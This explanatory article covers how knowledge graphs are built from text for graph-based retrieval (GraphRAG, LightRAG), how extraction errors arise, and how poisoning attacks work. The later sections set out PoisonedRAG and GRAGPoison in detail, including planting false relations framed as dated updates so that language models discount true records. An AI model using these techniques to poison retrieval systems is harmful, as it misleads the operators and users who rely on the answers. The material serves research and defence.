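# Knowledge-graph poisoning through automatic entity and relation extraction

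## How does text become a knowledge graph, and who can influence it?

A knowledge graph stores facts as nodes, which stand for things, and edges, which stand for relations between them. Each edge can be written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Firm A, supplies, Firm B". Software has extracted these graphs from ordinary text since at least the early 2000s. Early systems used hand-written rules and statistical patterns, while more recent ones use a large language model to list the facts in the text.

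Much of the current interest comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a document collection for material relevant to a user's question and passes it to a language model, which writes the answer. The usual search returns the passages closest in meaning to the question. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024) argued in *From Local to Global* that this fails for questions about a whole collection, such as what its main themes are, because no handful of passages contains the answer. Their system, Microsoft GraphRAG, builds a knowledge graph from the documents and searches that instead. Other systems do something similar, and the practice is called graph-based retrieval.

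The operators of these systems often do not control the source documents. Suppliers send them, employees edit them, and crawlers collect them from the web. An extractor (the model or rule set that finds entities and relations) turns the text into nodes and edges, so a mistake, a lie or a careless edit in one sentence can put false information in the graph, which the system may then use to answer many questions. In graph poisoning, someone deliberately manipulates the text so that the extractor creates false or harmful nodes and edges.

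### Two sentences about a supplier

Suppose a purchasing memo says: "Harlow Castings has supplied brake housings to Denby Motors since 2019. In March the company told Harlow that it would move half of its orders to Orrin Metals." A person can easily tell that Denby is the customer, that "Harlow" means Harlow Castings, and that Orrin is a planned supplier that may not have delivered anything yet.

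The software first cuts the memo into chunks, short stretches of text that it processes and later retrieves as single units. The graph-database company FalkorDB uses a default chunk of 1,000 characters, which overlaps the next by 100. An older edition of Microsoft's *Indexing Dataflow* gives a default of 300 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the newer edition that Mintlify hosts gives 1,200. Longer chunks cost less because the model runs fewer times, but Edge and colleagues warn that the model then misses more of the information early in each chunk. The model extracts from each chunk without access to the text outside it. If the cut falls between the two sentences, the second chunk opens with "the company" and doesn't identify which company, unless the overlap includes the first sentence. The first sentence is 71 characters long, so it would fit in a 100-character overlap,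 but it probably wouldn't if another sentence came between the two.

Next, named-entity recognition finds the names and gives each a type. The default types in Microsoft's *Outputs* are organization, person, geo (for places) and event. The three firms count as organizations. Brake housings match none of the four types and would normally get no node, though the words may still appear in a description. "Harlow" on its own is harder to classify because it is also a town in Essex, and the extractor must choose a type from one chunk. In FalkorDB, a dedicated recogniser proposes entities and a language model then checks them against the chunk.

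Extraction also requires working out what "the company", "it" and "its" refer to, which linguists call coreference resolution. Microsoft's *Indexing Methods* lists no separate step for this, so the language model has to do it during the other steps. A person can tell that Denby is moving its orders, because a firm would hardly announce such a thing to itself. A model that treats "Harlow" and "Harlow Castings" as different parties misses that clue, and may record that Harlow Castings is about to buy from Orrin Metals. In either case, the graph stores a name in place of the pronoun, so nobody who looks at the edge later can see that there was a choice.

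Entity resolution then determines which mentions share a node, and the methods are fairly crude. Edge and colleagues used exact string matching in their experiments, and Microsoft describes merging entities whose name and type both match. Bertelsmann's code walk-through, *How Microsoft GraphRAG Works Step by Step*, gives the example of one man who becomes two nodes, "Jon" and "Jon Márquez". A firm mentioned as both "Harlow" and "Harlow Castings" would also be split in two unless the model wrote out the full name both times. FalkorDB builds a node's identifier from the lower-case name plus the type, which keeps the town of Harlow separate from the firm, and by default it also merges on exact matches.

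HKUDS's *LightRAG*, an open-source system its developers present as a lightweight alternative to Microsoft's, is less strict about entity type. Lee's *Under the Covers With LightRAG* traces how the code groups all mentions of a name across chunks and then gives the node the most frequent type. In the version Lee read, Harlow the town and Harlow the firm would become a single node with the edges of both. If the firm came up more often, the node would be labeled an organization.

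Edge and colleagues consider their system fairly resilient to duplicate entities, since duplicates usually land in the same cluster and the model summarises them together. This is a reasonable defence when a firm appears under two names, but it doesn't help when different firms share a name, because the pipeline has already blended their descriptions before clustering starts. The pipeline also matches entities by name and type without checking who may read the documents it joins.

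*Dissecting GraphRAG* (Nishida, Munne and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter method. It linked each mention to an entry in an outside reference, such as the medical vocabulary MeSH or the encyclopedic database DBpedia, and merged only mentions linked to the same entry. This design suits drugs and baseball teams, but a small foundry probably has no entry to link to.

Relation extraction decides which pairs of entities are related, and how. The memo should yield "Harlow Castings, supplies, Denby Motors" and a more cautious relation that marks Orrin Metals as a planned supplier. If the extractor writes a plain "Orrin Metals, supplies, Denby Motors", the graph records a planned supplier as a current one. Tense, hedges and attribution are easy to lose because a short triple has little room for them. FalkorDB's *Graph Schema* records some of this uncertainty in a confidence field, with 1.0 for an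 explicit statement, 0.5 for an implied one and 0.2 for a weak inference. It also stores the character positions of the evidence sentence. However, the model that writes the edge also assigns its confidence score.

Even when extractors work as intended, they can add relationships that the text doesn't state. Edge and colleagues describe extraction as a form of abstractive summarization, and accept that the resulting relationships "may not be explicitly stated in the text". In their example, a passage reports that Quantum Systems acquired the chipmaker NeoChip in 2016 and that NeoChip has just had its first week of trading on an exchange. The extracted relationship is that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until it went public. This is a reasonable guess, but the passage doesn't rule out an earlier sale, and the guess enters the graph in the same form as a stated fact. Lee describes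 an optional second pass in LightRAG, called gleaning, in which the model is told that it missed many entities and relations and is asked for the rest. The wording is fixed, so the model gets this message even if it missed nothing.

The pipeline then merges the results from all chunks. Suppose a trade newsletter repeats that Harlow Castings supplies Denby Motors. In the 2024 paper, Edge and colleagues count the repetitions and use the count as the edge's weight. Microsoft now documents the weight as the sum of "strength" scores that the model assigns, one per instance. Under both rules, repetition makes an edge heavier, whether ten people reported the fact independently or one person wrote it ten times. LightRAG discards exact copies of a whole document but keeps reworded ones. It also sorts the two names in every relation, as Lee points out, so "Harlow to Denby" and "Denby to Harlow" become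 the same edge. Only the wording of the edge's description then shows which firm is the supplier.

Microsoft also has the model condense all the descriptions of a node or edge into one short summary. If one author wrote that Denby was leaving and another that the partnership had never been stronger, the model has to fit both claims into a sentence or two. HKUDS's LightRAG caps the number of chunks that can count as sources for an entity or relation. By default, it stops updating the description once the cap is exceeded, on the assumption that the description is rich enough by then. The description of a much-discussed firm is therefore based on the documents processed first.

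Microsoft's system finally stores the graph on disk as a set of tables. The row for an edge holds two names, a description, a weight, the combined number of edges at its two endpoints, and the identifiers of the chunks it came from. The original sentences stay in the chunk table, where they can be looked up by those identifiers. Because the row identifies the endpoints only by name, it does not record which Harlow the extractor meant, even when the town and the firm are separate nodes.

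### Mention edges, co-mention edges and typed triples

Not every system goes through all these steps, and what it means for an edge to be false depends on which ones it skips.

The simplest kind of graph uses mention edges, which link chunks of text to the entities they name. Two current systems, KET-RAG and HippoRAG 2, contain such a graph as one layer of a larger design. KET-RAG combines a smaller knowledge graph with a bipartite graph, whose edges run only between text nodes and keyword nodes. HippoRAG 2 has mention edges from passages to phrases, but a language model also extracts relations between the phrases. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) accordingly lists HippoRAG 2 as a knowledge graph, and lists literal text as what it passes to the answering model. A mention edge records only that a chunk names an entity, but it can still be wrong. If the memo is wrongly linked to Harlow the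 town, the system may fetch it for a question about Essex. The answering model then reads the memo's own sentences and has a decent chance of recognizing that they are irrelevant. The damage is to retrieval, because useless text takes up room and unrelated documents become linked.

A co-mention graph joins two entities because they occur in the same chunk. Microsoft offers one as FastGraphRAG, which uses conventional language-processing tools to extract noun phrases as entities and treats co-occurrence in a chunk as the relation, with no description. Its appeal is lower cost, since Microsoft estimates that graph extraction accounts for roughly 75% of the cost of indexing. The three firms and the brake housings in the memo alone yield six edges, one for each pair. One edge joins Harlow Castings to Orrin Metals, although the memo reports no dealings between them. That edge accurately records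 co-occurrence, but it becomes spurious when a later step treats it as evidence of a relationship, as when an algorithm groups the two firms into one cluster. Microsoft concedes that the graph is "quite a bit noisier" than the standard one and generally cuts the text into much smaller chunks, of 50 to 100 tokens, to improve it.

In the third kind, a language model writes out the relations. FalkorDB's version has typed triples in the strict sense. Each edge stores a relation type, such as WORKS_AT, and what FalkorDB calls a fact, a readable line that states the triple and its description. Standard Microsoft GraphRAG and LightRAG are also of this kind, but their edges have a free-text description instead of a type, and LightRAG adds keywords. A false edge in such a graph is a false sentence, such as "Orrin Metals supplies Harlow Castings", that looks exactly like a true entry. The answering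 model may receive that sentence without the memo.

Within this family, results depend on how freely the extractor can choose relation types. Nishida and colleagues compared small models they had trained to produce a fixed list of relation types with a large model given a few examples in its instructions. The small models gave cleaner triples and more reliable answers. The large model could pick up relations outside the list, but it also made up relation types, which the researchers left in the graph. A fixed list, however, keeps out any true relation that is not on it.

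### From a question to an edge

Someone now asks which firms a fire at Orrin Metals would affect. In what Microsoft calls local search, the system turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. It then compares this embedding with those of the entity descriptions. The nearest entities become the starting points, which *KET-RAG* (2025) calls seed nodes. The system follows the edges from Orrin Metals to neighbours such as Denby Motors, then writes that part of the graph out as text for the answering model. According to *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model receives entities, relations, chunks of the original text, and summaries of the clusters involved. Not everything fits, so the system ranks the candidates, partly by the number of edges at a node.

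The question is compared with descriptions that the extractor wrote, so the source document's wording matters less than in ordinary passage search. An author cannot rely on repeating the question in a passage to get it retrieved.

LightRAG can also search for relations directly. According to Neo4j's *Under the Covers With LightRAG*, the system extracts high-level keywords from the question and compares them with embeddings of the relations, each made from the two entity names, the relation's keywords and its description. It then fetches the matching edge from the graph. A question about supply disruption in general could therefore retrieve the edge between Orrin and Denby, even though the user named neither. HKUDS lists five search modes, and the default, "mix", combines this relation search with entity search and plain passage search.

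Microsoft GraphRAG answers questions about a whole collection differently, using reports written at indexing time. The Leiden algorithm divides the graph into communities of closely connected nodes, then divides those into smaller ones, and the language model writes a report on each community. When a question arrives, the system shuffles the reports, splits them into batches and has the model draft a partial answer from each batch, with a score from 0 to 100 for how helpful it is. The system drops answers that score 0 and builds the final answer from the rest, starting with the highest-scoring. LightRAG doesn't use community reports, which is much of the reason it costs less to run.

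A false edge is easier to catch in local search than in global search. In local search, the answering model may receive both the edge and the original chunk, so it can detect that "supplies" overstates "would move". In global search, it receives only the reports. By then a language model has rewritten the memo about three times, as a description, as a merged description and as part of a report, and a higher-level report can add another rewrite. Any of these rewrites could drop the memo's "would".

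### Who can change what the graph holds

The easiest way to influence the graph is to add a document. Often this takes no special rights. For example, a vendor can send a brochure, or a stranger can publish a web page that a crawler picks up. Liang and colleagues studied an attacker who can add a limited amount of text to the collection but cannot read the existing documents, see the graph or touch any component of the system. Attackers of this kind have a set of questions whose answers they want to corrupt, and must guess from those questions alone which entities and relations the graph contains. An added document cannot remove the true edge, so the false edge has to compete with it during merging, ranking and answer generation.

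Someone who can edit a trusted document is in a stronger position. This might be a colleague with access to a shared wiki or an outsider with a stolen password. Changing "would move" to "has moved" adds no new file for a filter to inspect, and the resulting edge still points back to a trusted source. An editor can also remove a true edge by deleting its source sentence, or making that sentence vague, before the next indexing run.

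Errors can also enter the graph without anyone planting them. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *RAG Safety* that even graphs an organisation curates internally can hardly avoid disturbance when they are built automatically, because extraction is noisy and names are linked imperfectly. The word "company" in the memo could be misread without anyone intending it. Someone who later finds the edge between Orrin Metals and Harlow Castings may have no way to tell from the edge whether it was accidental or deliberate.

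Other papers assume an attacker who can write triples directly into the database. Zhao and colleagues let the attacker inspect the whole graph and insert a small number of triples per question, using only entities and relations already present so that the triples attract less notice. *DMI-RAG*, by Fei, Fei and colleagues, lets the attacker insert, delete and relabel edges, up to 10, 20 or 30% of the total. This access is realistic for open graphs such as Wikidata, which users can edit. For a company's private graph, it would require a break-in or a badly configured server. Such misconfiguration is plausible because, as HKUDS warns, the LightRAG server accepts connections on all network interfaces by default and leaves every endpoint public until the operator sets up authentication.

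The literature sometimes conflates writing triples directly into a graph with planting text for an extractor to process. Fei and colleagues cite an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, as evidence that five to ten injected triples per question are enough to flip an answer. Liang and colleagues, who ran PoisonedRAG against Microsoft GraphRAG and LightRAG, describe it as injecting short passages of text, five per question in their default setting. A triple written directly into the database is assumed to be in the graph exactly as worded, whereas an extractor may skip a planted sentence, rephrase it or attach it to the wrong entity. Success rates for direct writes are therefore weak evidence of how often planted text would succeed.

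Comparing the graph with its source text could expose a triple inserted directly into the graph, because no chunk supports it. Planted documents call for a different check, because they supply text that supports the false edge, so it would pass the comparison.

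## How do false nodes and edges arise without an attacker?

Documents written in good faith also produce false edges. An extractor can misread a name or overlook a "not", and the pipeline can merge two people who share a name. Anyone looking for signs of an attack has to distinguish them from these ordinary mistakes, which measured error rates suggest are common.

### From a misread name to a false edge

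The first errors come from deciding what counts as an entity. Given "Denby paid Harlow £40,000 in March", an extractor may create nodes for "£40,000" and "March", which then link Denby to every other firm that paid that sum or did something in March. It may also cut a name short, as in "Musk" for "Elon Musk", an example from *Don't Worry About Quality* (Ma, Qin and colleagues, 2026). Or it may give an entity the wrong type. In *TRACE* (Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), a language model used to build a graph of computer-security threats sometimes labelled hacking tools as attack techniques. Microsoft's system matches entities on both name and type, so this error could give one tool two nodes.

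Some extracted entities do not appear by name in the text. Amirmoshiri, Sahneh and Jangjou (2026), in *From Document Silos to Process Intelligence*, built a graph from 38 documents about how the drug company Sanofi developed the manufacturing process for one medicine. Of the graph's 537 entities, 222 had no direct link to any chunk. Some of these were harmless abstractions such as "solvent", but others were labels the model had made up, such as "S3_reaction" for a step in the process.

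Entity resolution can merge different entities into one node. If one document says "Maria Lopez signed the Orrin contract" and another, about a different woman, says "Maria Lopez joined the hospital board", a pipeline that matches on names will create one woman who did both. When the documents belong to different tenants, the merged node also connects material that access rules keep apart. Matching on embeddings can cause false merges too. Lairgi, Moncla and colleagues (2025), in *ATOM*, merge entities whose embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.8, and they acknowledge that this can join "gpt-5" to "gpt-3.5". Their merging was over 99% precise in tests on COVID-19 news, but I expect names that differ by one digit to be rarer there than in a parts catalogue.

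The opposite error is to split one entity into two nodes, as with "Harlow" and "Harlow Castings", so a search that starts from one node misses the edges of the other. Chemists write the same solvent as acetonitrile, MeCN, ACN or CH₃CN, and Amirmoshiri and colleagues compiled a synonym table for such cases. Exact names, recorded aliases and that table produced 88.8% of their merges, while embedding similarity produced 2%. *Less is More* (2025) argues that without any entity resolution the documents' graphs never connect, and graph-based retrieval finds no more than ordinary passage search would.

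Relation extraction has the widest range of errors. Ma and colleagues checked by hand what five language models had extracted from the sentences needed to answer sampled questions. All five made the same kinds of mistake, in different proportions:

- **An unstated relation.** "Karl Marx was born in Trier and studied at the University of Bonn" became "Trier, related_to, Bonn".
- **A vague relation.** Jeremy Renner's nomination for an Academy Award became "associated with", which would fit a winner or a presenter equally well.
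- **A reversed meaning.** A report that did not find a link between Drug A and stroke became "Drug A, associated with, increased risk of stroke".
- **A lost qualifier.** "In 2002, Elon Musk founded SpaceX" lost its year. That does little harm here, but "supplied Denby until 2019" without its date turns a former supplier into a current one.
- **A missing edge.** The graph recorded which chip powers a phone and where Apple has its headquarters, but not that Apple designed the chip.

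*LinearRAG* (2025) gives another example of extraction dropping a negation, in which "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity" becomes a triple meaning that he did. Extraction can also drop the condition from a hypothetical claim or the attribution from a quoted one. "If Orrin fails its audit, Denby will return to Harlow" may become "Denby, returned to, Harlow", and "a rival claims that Harlow is insolvent" may become a plain statement that Harlow is insolvent.

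Dates can also be wrong rather than missing. Lairgi and colleagues describe a news article from 23 January 2020 reporting that a virus had spread to at least ten other countries. Graphiti, a system that builds graphs with dated edges, would record the spread as starting that day, although it could have started weeks earlier.

### How accurate are current extractors?

Researchers usually report precision, the share of extracted items that are correct, and recall, the share of items in the text that the extractor finds. F1 combines the two into one score. The table gives results from 2025 and 2026, including those from *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Biomedical Relation Extraction* (2026), which tested extraction from single sentences.

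| Task and text | Extractor | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities, biomedical abstracts (CDR) | Small trained model | 87.7 | 89.1 | Nishida and colleagues |
| Entities, biomedical abstracts (CDR) | GPT-4o-mini | 60.6 | 80.8 | Nishida and colleagues |
| Entities, Wikipedia (Linked-DocRED) | Small trained model | 88.2 | 88.0 | Nishida and colleagues |
| Entities, Wikipedia (Linked-DocRED) | GPT-4o-mini | 70.7 | 76.1 | Nishida and colleagues |
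| Entities, security repair notices | Language model with retrieved examples | 86.1 | 76.9 | Xu and colleagues |
| Relations, biomedical abstracts (CDR) | Small trained model | 66.0 | 70.2 | Nishida and colleagues |
| Relations, biomedical abstracts (CDR) | GPT-4o-mini | 38.2 | 90.2 | Nishida and colleagues |
| Relations, Wikipedia (Linked-DocRED) | Small trained model | 66.5 | 58.9 | Nishida and colleagues |
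| Relations, Wikipedia (Linked-DocRED) | GPT-4o-mini | 10.8 | 18.7 | Nishida and colleagues |
| Relations, biomedical sentences | ModernBERT, a small trained model | 64 | 64 | *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Biomedical Relation Extraction* |
| Relations, biomedical sentences | Gemini 2.0 Pro, no examples | 79 | 85 | *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Biomedical Relation Extraction* |
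| Facts, news paragraphs | GPT-4.1 | 66.7 | 40.5 | Lairgi and colleagues |

Relations are harder to extract than entities. On the biomedical abstracts, GPT-4o-mini found nine in ten of the true relations, but more than six in ten of the relations it listed were wrong. The 10.8% on Wikipedia is far worse but probably overstates the problem. The model invented relation types that could not match the fixed list, and Lairgi and colleagues point to known labelling inconsistencies in DocRED, the collection behind this test. If annotators left out a true relation, the test penalizes an extractor for finding it.

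I think the small models' strong results in the Nishida figures come more from their training than from their size. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even in 2024, and it was given only three examples. Gemini 2.0 Pro, with no examples, comfortably beat the trained small models on single sentences. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026), where both large and small models were trained, all eight language models with at least 13 billion parameters beat both smaller BERT models.

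In the Japanese study, scores also depended on whether a name's boundaries had to be exact. One BERT model had an F1 of 0.836 under a relaxed standard and 0.764 when the extracted words had to match exactly. A human reader may accept a nearly right name, but a pipeline that merges on exact strings gives it a separate node.

Accuracy also varies with the text. Xu and colleagues got an F1 of 81% on repair notices, which follow a regular format, but only 73 to 74% on research papers and threat reports. Names nested inside other names, such as "Bonn" in "University of Bonn", are also harder to extract correctly. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026), a group of open language models averaged an F1 of about 91% on datasets without nested names and 80% on datasets with them.

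Lairgi and colleagues tried to recover the facts that extractors miss in longer passages by having a model first rewrite the news paragraphs as short sentences with one fact each. Recall rose from 40.5% to 72.0%, but precision fell from 66.7% to 57.2%, partly because the rewriting added plausible facts that were not in the reference answers. When the dates also had to be right, precision was below 30% with or without the rewriting. The gain in recall may be somewhat overstated, since Claude Sonnet 4 both did the rewriting and drafted the reference answers, which people then corrected. The researchers had to keep chunks under 400 tokens, a third of Microsoft's newer default, to keep recall above 80% in the rewriting step.

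### The same text, extracted twice

Running the same extractor twice on the same text can produce different graphs. Lairgi and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 three times on the news paragraphs with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. They compared the runs by Jaccard similarity, the number of facts two runs share divided by the number of distinct facts across both. The second and third runs scored only about 0.21 and 0.22 against the first. If two runs each yield 100 facts, a score of 0.21 means they share about 35.

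Starting from single-fact sentences raised the scores to between 0.53 and 0.55, or about 70 shared facts out of 100. Some of the remaining difference may be trivial, because the same fact can count as two if the relation names or dates differ slightly. But the researchers repeated only the extraction, so rewriting the paragraphs again could add more variation.

Repeated extraction gives more consistent results on other material. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.79 and 0.89 for claims extracted repeatedly from reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its answer. These traces tend to make one claim at a time, which may explain the consistency.

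Amirmoshiri and colleagues extracted one document twice at each of two temperatures. They got 94 and 91 entities at 0.2, and 83 and 86 at zero. The totals are close, but the descriptions and the links to source chunks also changed between runs. They suspect that the hosted model service itself varies, and that an early difference then affects how later steps merge near-duplicates. They note that two runs per setting are too few to isolate the effect of temperature.

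Differences between extraction runs make errors hard to investigate. A false edge may disappear when someone rebuilds the graph to look for its cause, and a rebuild after a harmless edit may change unrelated edges. Xu and colleagues ran each model three times to extract relations and kept every relation that any run found. This recovers true relations that one run missed, but it also keeps false ones that appeared only once.

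### What errors do to an answer

Many questions require following several edges in a row, such as from a foundry to a parts maker to a carmaker to a car model. If each edge is correct with probability 0.9 and errors are independent, all three edges in that path are correct with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. With 0.66 per edge, roughly the precision of the trained relation extractors in the table, that probability drops to about 0.29.

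Edge errors are not fully independent, since one misread sentence can spoil two edges, but the effect is limited. If each of the three edges in a path is right 90% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.73 if their errors are independent. It can't be lower than 0.7, when the errors never coincide, or higher than 0.9, when they always do. The path's two intermediate nodes also have to be right. If each has an independent 5% chance of being a bad merge, 0.73 drops to about 0.66.

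When a path is broken, the answering model may still answer correctly by using the source text, a second path or its own memory. Nishida and colleagues measured the effect on answers by testing a system on the same questions with three graphs built from the same documents. Human annotators supplied the triples for one graph, small trained models for another, and GPT-4o-mini for the third. The score was the share of correct answers that the system named. In the default set-up, the biomedical scores were 11.7% with the human-annotated graph, 7.7% with the small models' graph and 4.8% with GPT-4o-mini's. The Wikipedia scores, in the same order, were 18.3%, 18.2% and 14.5%.

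The graph's quality mattered more once the rest of the system worked well. When each node was grouped with its immediate neighbours and the groups were written out by template, the system scored 56.7% on the biomedical questions with the human triples and 28.0% with GPT-4o-mini's. (The paper's text credits the 56.7% to the trained models, but its tables show that it came from the human triples.) Accurate extraction is not enough by itself, since the system scored only 24.4% with the human triples and the default clustering.

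In the default set-up on Wikipedia, the retrieved material contained 33.0% of the triples needed for the answers when the trained models built the graph, but only 5.6% when GPT-4o-mini did. Yet the answer score fell by less than four points, probably because GPT-4o, which wrote the answers, had learned much of Wikipedia during training. It could not fill gaps this way when answering questions about a company's private memos.

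These scores may understate the harm from false edges in particular. They count how many correct answers the system named and ignore wrong ones, so a false edge that adds a wrong supplier to an otherwise complete list doesn't lower the score. The researchers also generated the questions from the human-annotated graph, so that graph was certain to contain every answer.

Ma and colleagues changed only the model that extracted the graph, keeping the pipeline and instructions fixed, and scored the answers by F1, which penalises wrong words. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts, HippoRAG 2 had an F1 of 17.6% with the weakest extractor and 43.1% with the strongest. Their own system, CS-RAG, ranged only from 41.9% to 45.6%. It breaks a question into steps and goes back to the source passages whenever the graph has no clear candidate for a step.

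CS-RAG achieves this impressive result largely by not relying on the graph. With the weakest extractor, it used graph edges to settle only 13.8% of the steps on MuSiQue. The researchers also deliberately damaged the graph, giving each triple a 10 to 50% chance of an error. The older systems lost accuracy, generally faster when the damage was close to the entities in the question, while CS-RAG's accuracy barely changed. Only the graph was damaged, so CS-RAG could still fall back on accurate passages. That fallback would not offer the same protection if the passages themselves were false.

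Many extracted triples seem to make no difference to accuracy. When *MemGraphRAG* (2026) removed the 40% of triples with the rarest patterns, accuracy went from 64.85% to 65.28%. The gain is too small to mean much, but the removal evidently did no harm. In the same study's medical test, GFM-RAG, a graph-based system, retrieved more of the relevant material than ordinary passage search (84.3% against 62.9%) but answered less accurately. The study attributes this to the extra noise retrieved with that material.

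### Errors that feed further errors

Researchers ran into these problems well before they used language models for extraction. Training a relation extractor takes thousands of labelled sentences, which are expensive. Distant supervision, a method that became popular after 2009, took the labels from an existing database instead, on the assumption that any sentence naming two related entities expresses their relation. If the database lists Harlow Castings as a supplier of Denby Motors, then "Harlow Castings sued Denby Motors" becomes a training example of "supplies".

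An extractor trained on enough such sentences learns to treat "sued" as a sign of a supply relationship, and applies this to firms that aren't in the database. More text doesn't help if it repeats the same misleading pattern. Later methods assumed only that at least one of the sentences naming a pair expresses the relation, rather than all of them. Treating a co-mention edge as a real relationship is cruder than even the original assumption, because no database confirms that the two entities are related.

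NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, added a feedback loop. Carnegie Mellon University started it in 2010 with a list of categories and relations and a few examples of each. It searched the web for phrases that often appeared around those examples, used the phrases to find new facts, and used the new facts to find more phrases. In one well-known error, it classified "Internet cookies" as baked goods. Sentences about deleting cookies then led it to classify computer files as baked goods too.

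NELL's developers had expected some drift, so they combined several extraction methods and added rules about which categories could not overlap. Even so, they estimated in 2010 that the precision of newly added facts had fallen from about 90% early in the run to 57% after roughly two months. People occasionally had to correct the system.

A pipeline that extracts each document separately avoids this loop, but some current systems bring it back. Xu and colleagues keep a store of earlier extractions and show the model relevant ones as a guide to new text. *TRIAGE* (2026) warns that models produce too many relations resembling the examples they are given and miss true ones that don't fit the pattern. A wrong triple in the store could therefore make the same mistake more likely in later documents. Xu and colleagues describe their store as curated, which should help if the curation removes wrong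 triples before the model sees them.

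## How can an added document plant a false relation?

An outsider who plants a false claim in an added document relies on the extractor to copy it into the graph. Ordinary passage search has no extraction step, and planted false claims work well against it. In PoisonedRAG, a common benchmark attack, each planted passage repeats the target question to help the search find it, then gives a wrong answer.

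Liang and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on plain passage search and on Microsoft GraphRAG and LightRAG, two graph-based systems that used GPT-4o-mini. On MuSiQue, the attack's success rate fell from 88.4% with plain search to 57.6% with GraphRAG. It fell from 97.4% to 68.4% on cyber-security questions, by about 12 points on geography questions, and by about 11 points on medical questions. The results for LightRAG were similar.

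### Why a planted answer gets lost

Suppose someone asks which town Denby Motors' brake housings come from. The graph holds the answer in two edges, one linking Denby to its supplier, Harlow Castings, and one linking Harlow Castings to a town. A PoisonedRAG passage states only that the housings come from Leeds. From this, the extractor adds at most an edge between Denby and Leeds, which leaves the two correct edges intact.

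Often the false claim never reaches the answering model. Liang and colleagues note that the extractor may leave out the part of the passage that contains it. The model also tends to write the accurate description when it sees the true and false claims together. In Microsoft's pipeline, this can happen when the model condenses several descriptions of a node into one. If a false edge remains in the graph, it still has to rank highly enough to be retrieved. Entities with many edges rank higher, and a newly planted entity has few. In these tests, the search started from only five entities and kept only the five top-ranked relations, so a weakly connected claim could easily be left out.

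These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not count how many planted claims failed at each stage. GPT-4o-mini probably also relies on its own knowledge to correct false claims, and the tests used public material that was probably in its training data. It would not have such knowledge about the contents of a private purchasing memo.

The size of the fall is also uncertain, because Liang and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a successful attack, and plain passage search may get more of these two-step questions wrong even without one. They also generated the questions from the clean graph, which favours the systems that search it. Their listed settings appear to let plain search retrieve only 3 items, against 60 for LightRAG, so everything plain search retrieved could be planted text.

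Even so, a second experiment suggests that the resistance is real. In *KEPo*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the system gave the attacker's chosen answer. They also reported the success rate among questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. By that stricter count, PoisonedRAG's success on MuSiQue fell from 82.5% with plain search to 46.4% with local search in a small open-source version of Microsoft GraphRAG. On questions about cancer guidelines, it fell from 70.4% to 10.6%.

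### Poisoning a step that several questions share

Liang and colleagues then designed an attack for graphs, called GRAGPoison. It changes one of the relations that lead to the final answer, rather than planting the answer itself. If the graph falsely lists Orrin Metals as the supplier of Denby's brake housings, the system will follow a true edge to Orrin's town.

The same false relation can also corrupt the answers to other questions. Questions about who owns the foundry that supplies Denby's brake housings and which strikes could interrupt deliveries also depend on who the supplier is. GRAGPoison starts with the questions whose answers the attacker wants to corrupt and uses a language model to break each into steps. These steps can show that all three questions depend on the same supplier, even without its name.

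The attack then chooses the relation that the most questions share, sets those questions aside, and repeats this with the rest until it has covered them all. This greedy method does not always find the smallest set of relations, but it is fast and comes reasonably close. In the main tests, each planted relation affected an average of 2.3 to 3.4 questions, depending on the subject.

For each chosen relation, the attack creates a false version that replaces one entity with another of the same type, such as one foundry with another, and otherwise keeps the wording close to the original. Questions about Denby's supplier tend to resemble a description of the supply relation, so they also resemble the planted entity's description, and the search is likely to select that entity. GRAGPoison also adds supporting relations around the planted entity to raise its rank.

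If the added document only stated that Orrin supplies the housings, the answering model would be left with two conflicting suppliers and might detect the conflict. GRAGPoison therefore presents the false relation as a later change. The text gives a recent date, states that the old relation no longer holds, and includes a reason for the change. The model can then treat the true record as out of date instead of choosing between contradictory claims.

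The date contributes most to this effect. Without it, the success rate fell by an average of 18.3 percentage points across the four sets of questions, and by 32.9 points on cyber-security. Leaving out the reason lowered the rate by 11.6 points on average, and leaving out the denial lowered it by 7.0. Liang and colleagues attribute the date's effect to the limits of the answering model's training. If an event supposedly happened after the training data ends, there is less reason for the model to rely on what it learned in training.

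This disguise makes the attack hard to filter out. Companies do change suppliers, and the genuine memo about Denby and Orrin reports a plan to do so. A system that rejected every claim that a newer fact had replaced an older one would also reject many of the updates its operators want.

### What GRAGPoison achieved

The main tests used about 300 questions on each of four subjects. The geographic documents came from Wikipedia. For medicine and cyber-security, the researchers filled text templates with entries from public databases. GPT-4o wrote the planted text for the results below, with a limit of 30 tokens per passage.

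| Questions | PoisonedRAG on plain search (%) | PoisonedRAG on Microsoft GraphRAG (%) | GRAGPoison on Microsoft GraphRAG (%) | Planted tokens per question, PoisonedRAG | Planted tokens per question, GRAGPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 88.4 | 57.6 | 89.2 | 148.3 | 122.3 |
| Geography | 71.6 | 59.3 | 76.1 | 154.2 | 104.7 |
| Medicine | 69.5 | 58.9 | 75.8 | 164.8 | 133.0 |
| Cyber-security | 97.4 | 68.4 | 96.4 | 138.4 | 116.5 |

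GRAGPoison brings the attack success rate against the graph roughly back to the level that PoisonedRAG reaches against plain search. The results suggest that an attacker who understands how the graph works can overcome most of its resistance, but they give little reason to think that a graph is easier to poison than a collection of passages.

GRAGPoison uses less text than PoisonedRAG, but the reduction is smaller than the 68% that Liang and colleagues claim in their introduction. With GPT-4o, it used at best 68% as many tokens, a reduction of 32%. The reduction reached 58% when Llama 3.1-8B, a much smaller model, wrote the text for both attacks. Even GRAGPoison's lowest total with GPT-4o was more than 30,000 planted tokens for 300 questions. An attacker interested in only a handful of questions needs far less text, but may not find a relation that the questions share.

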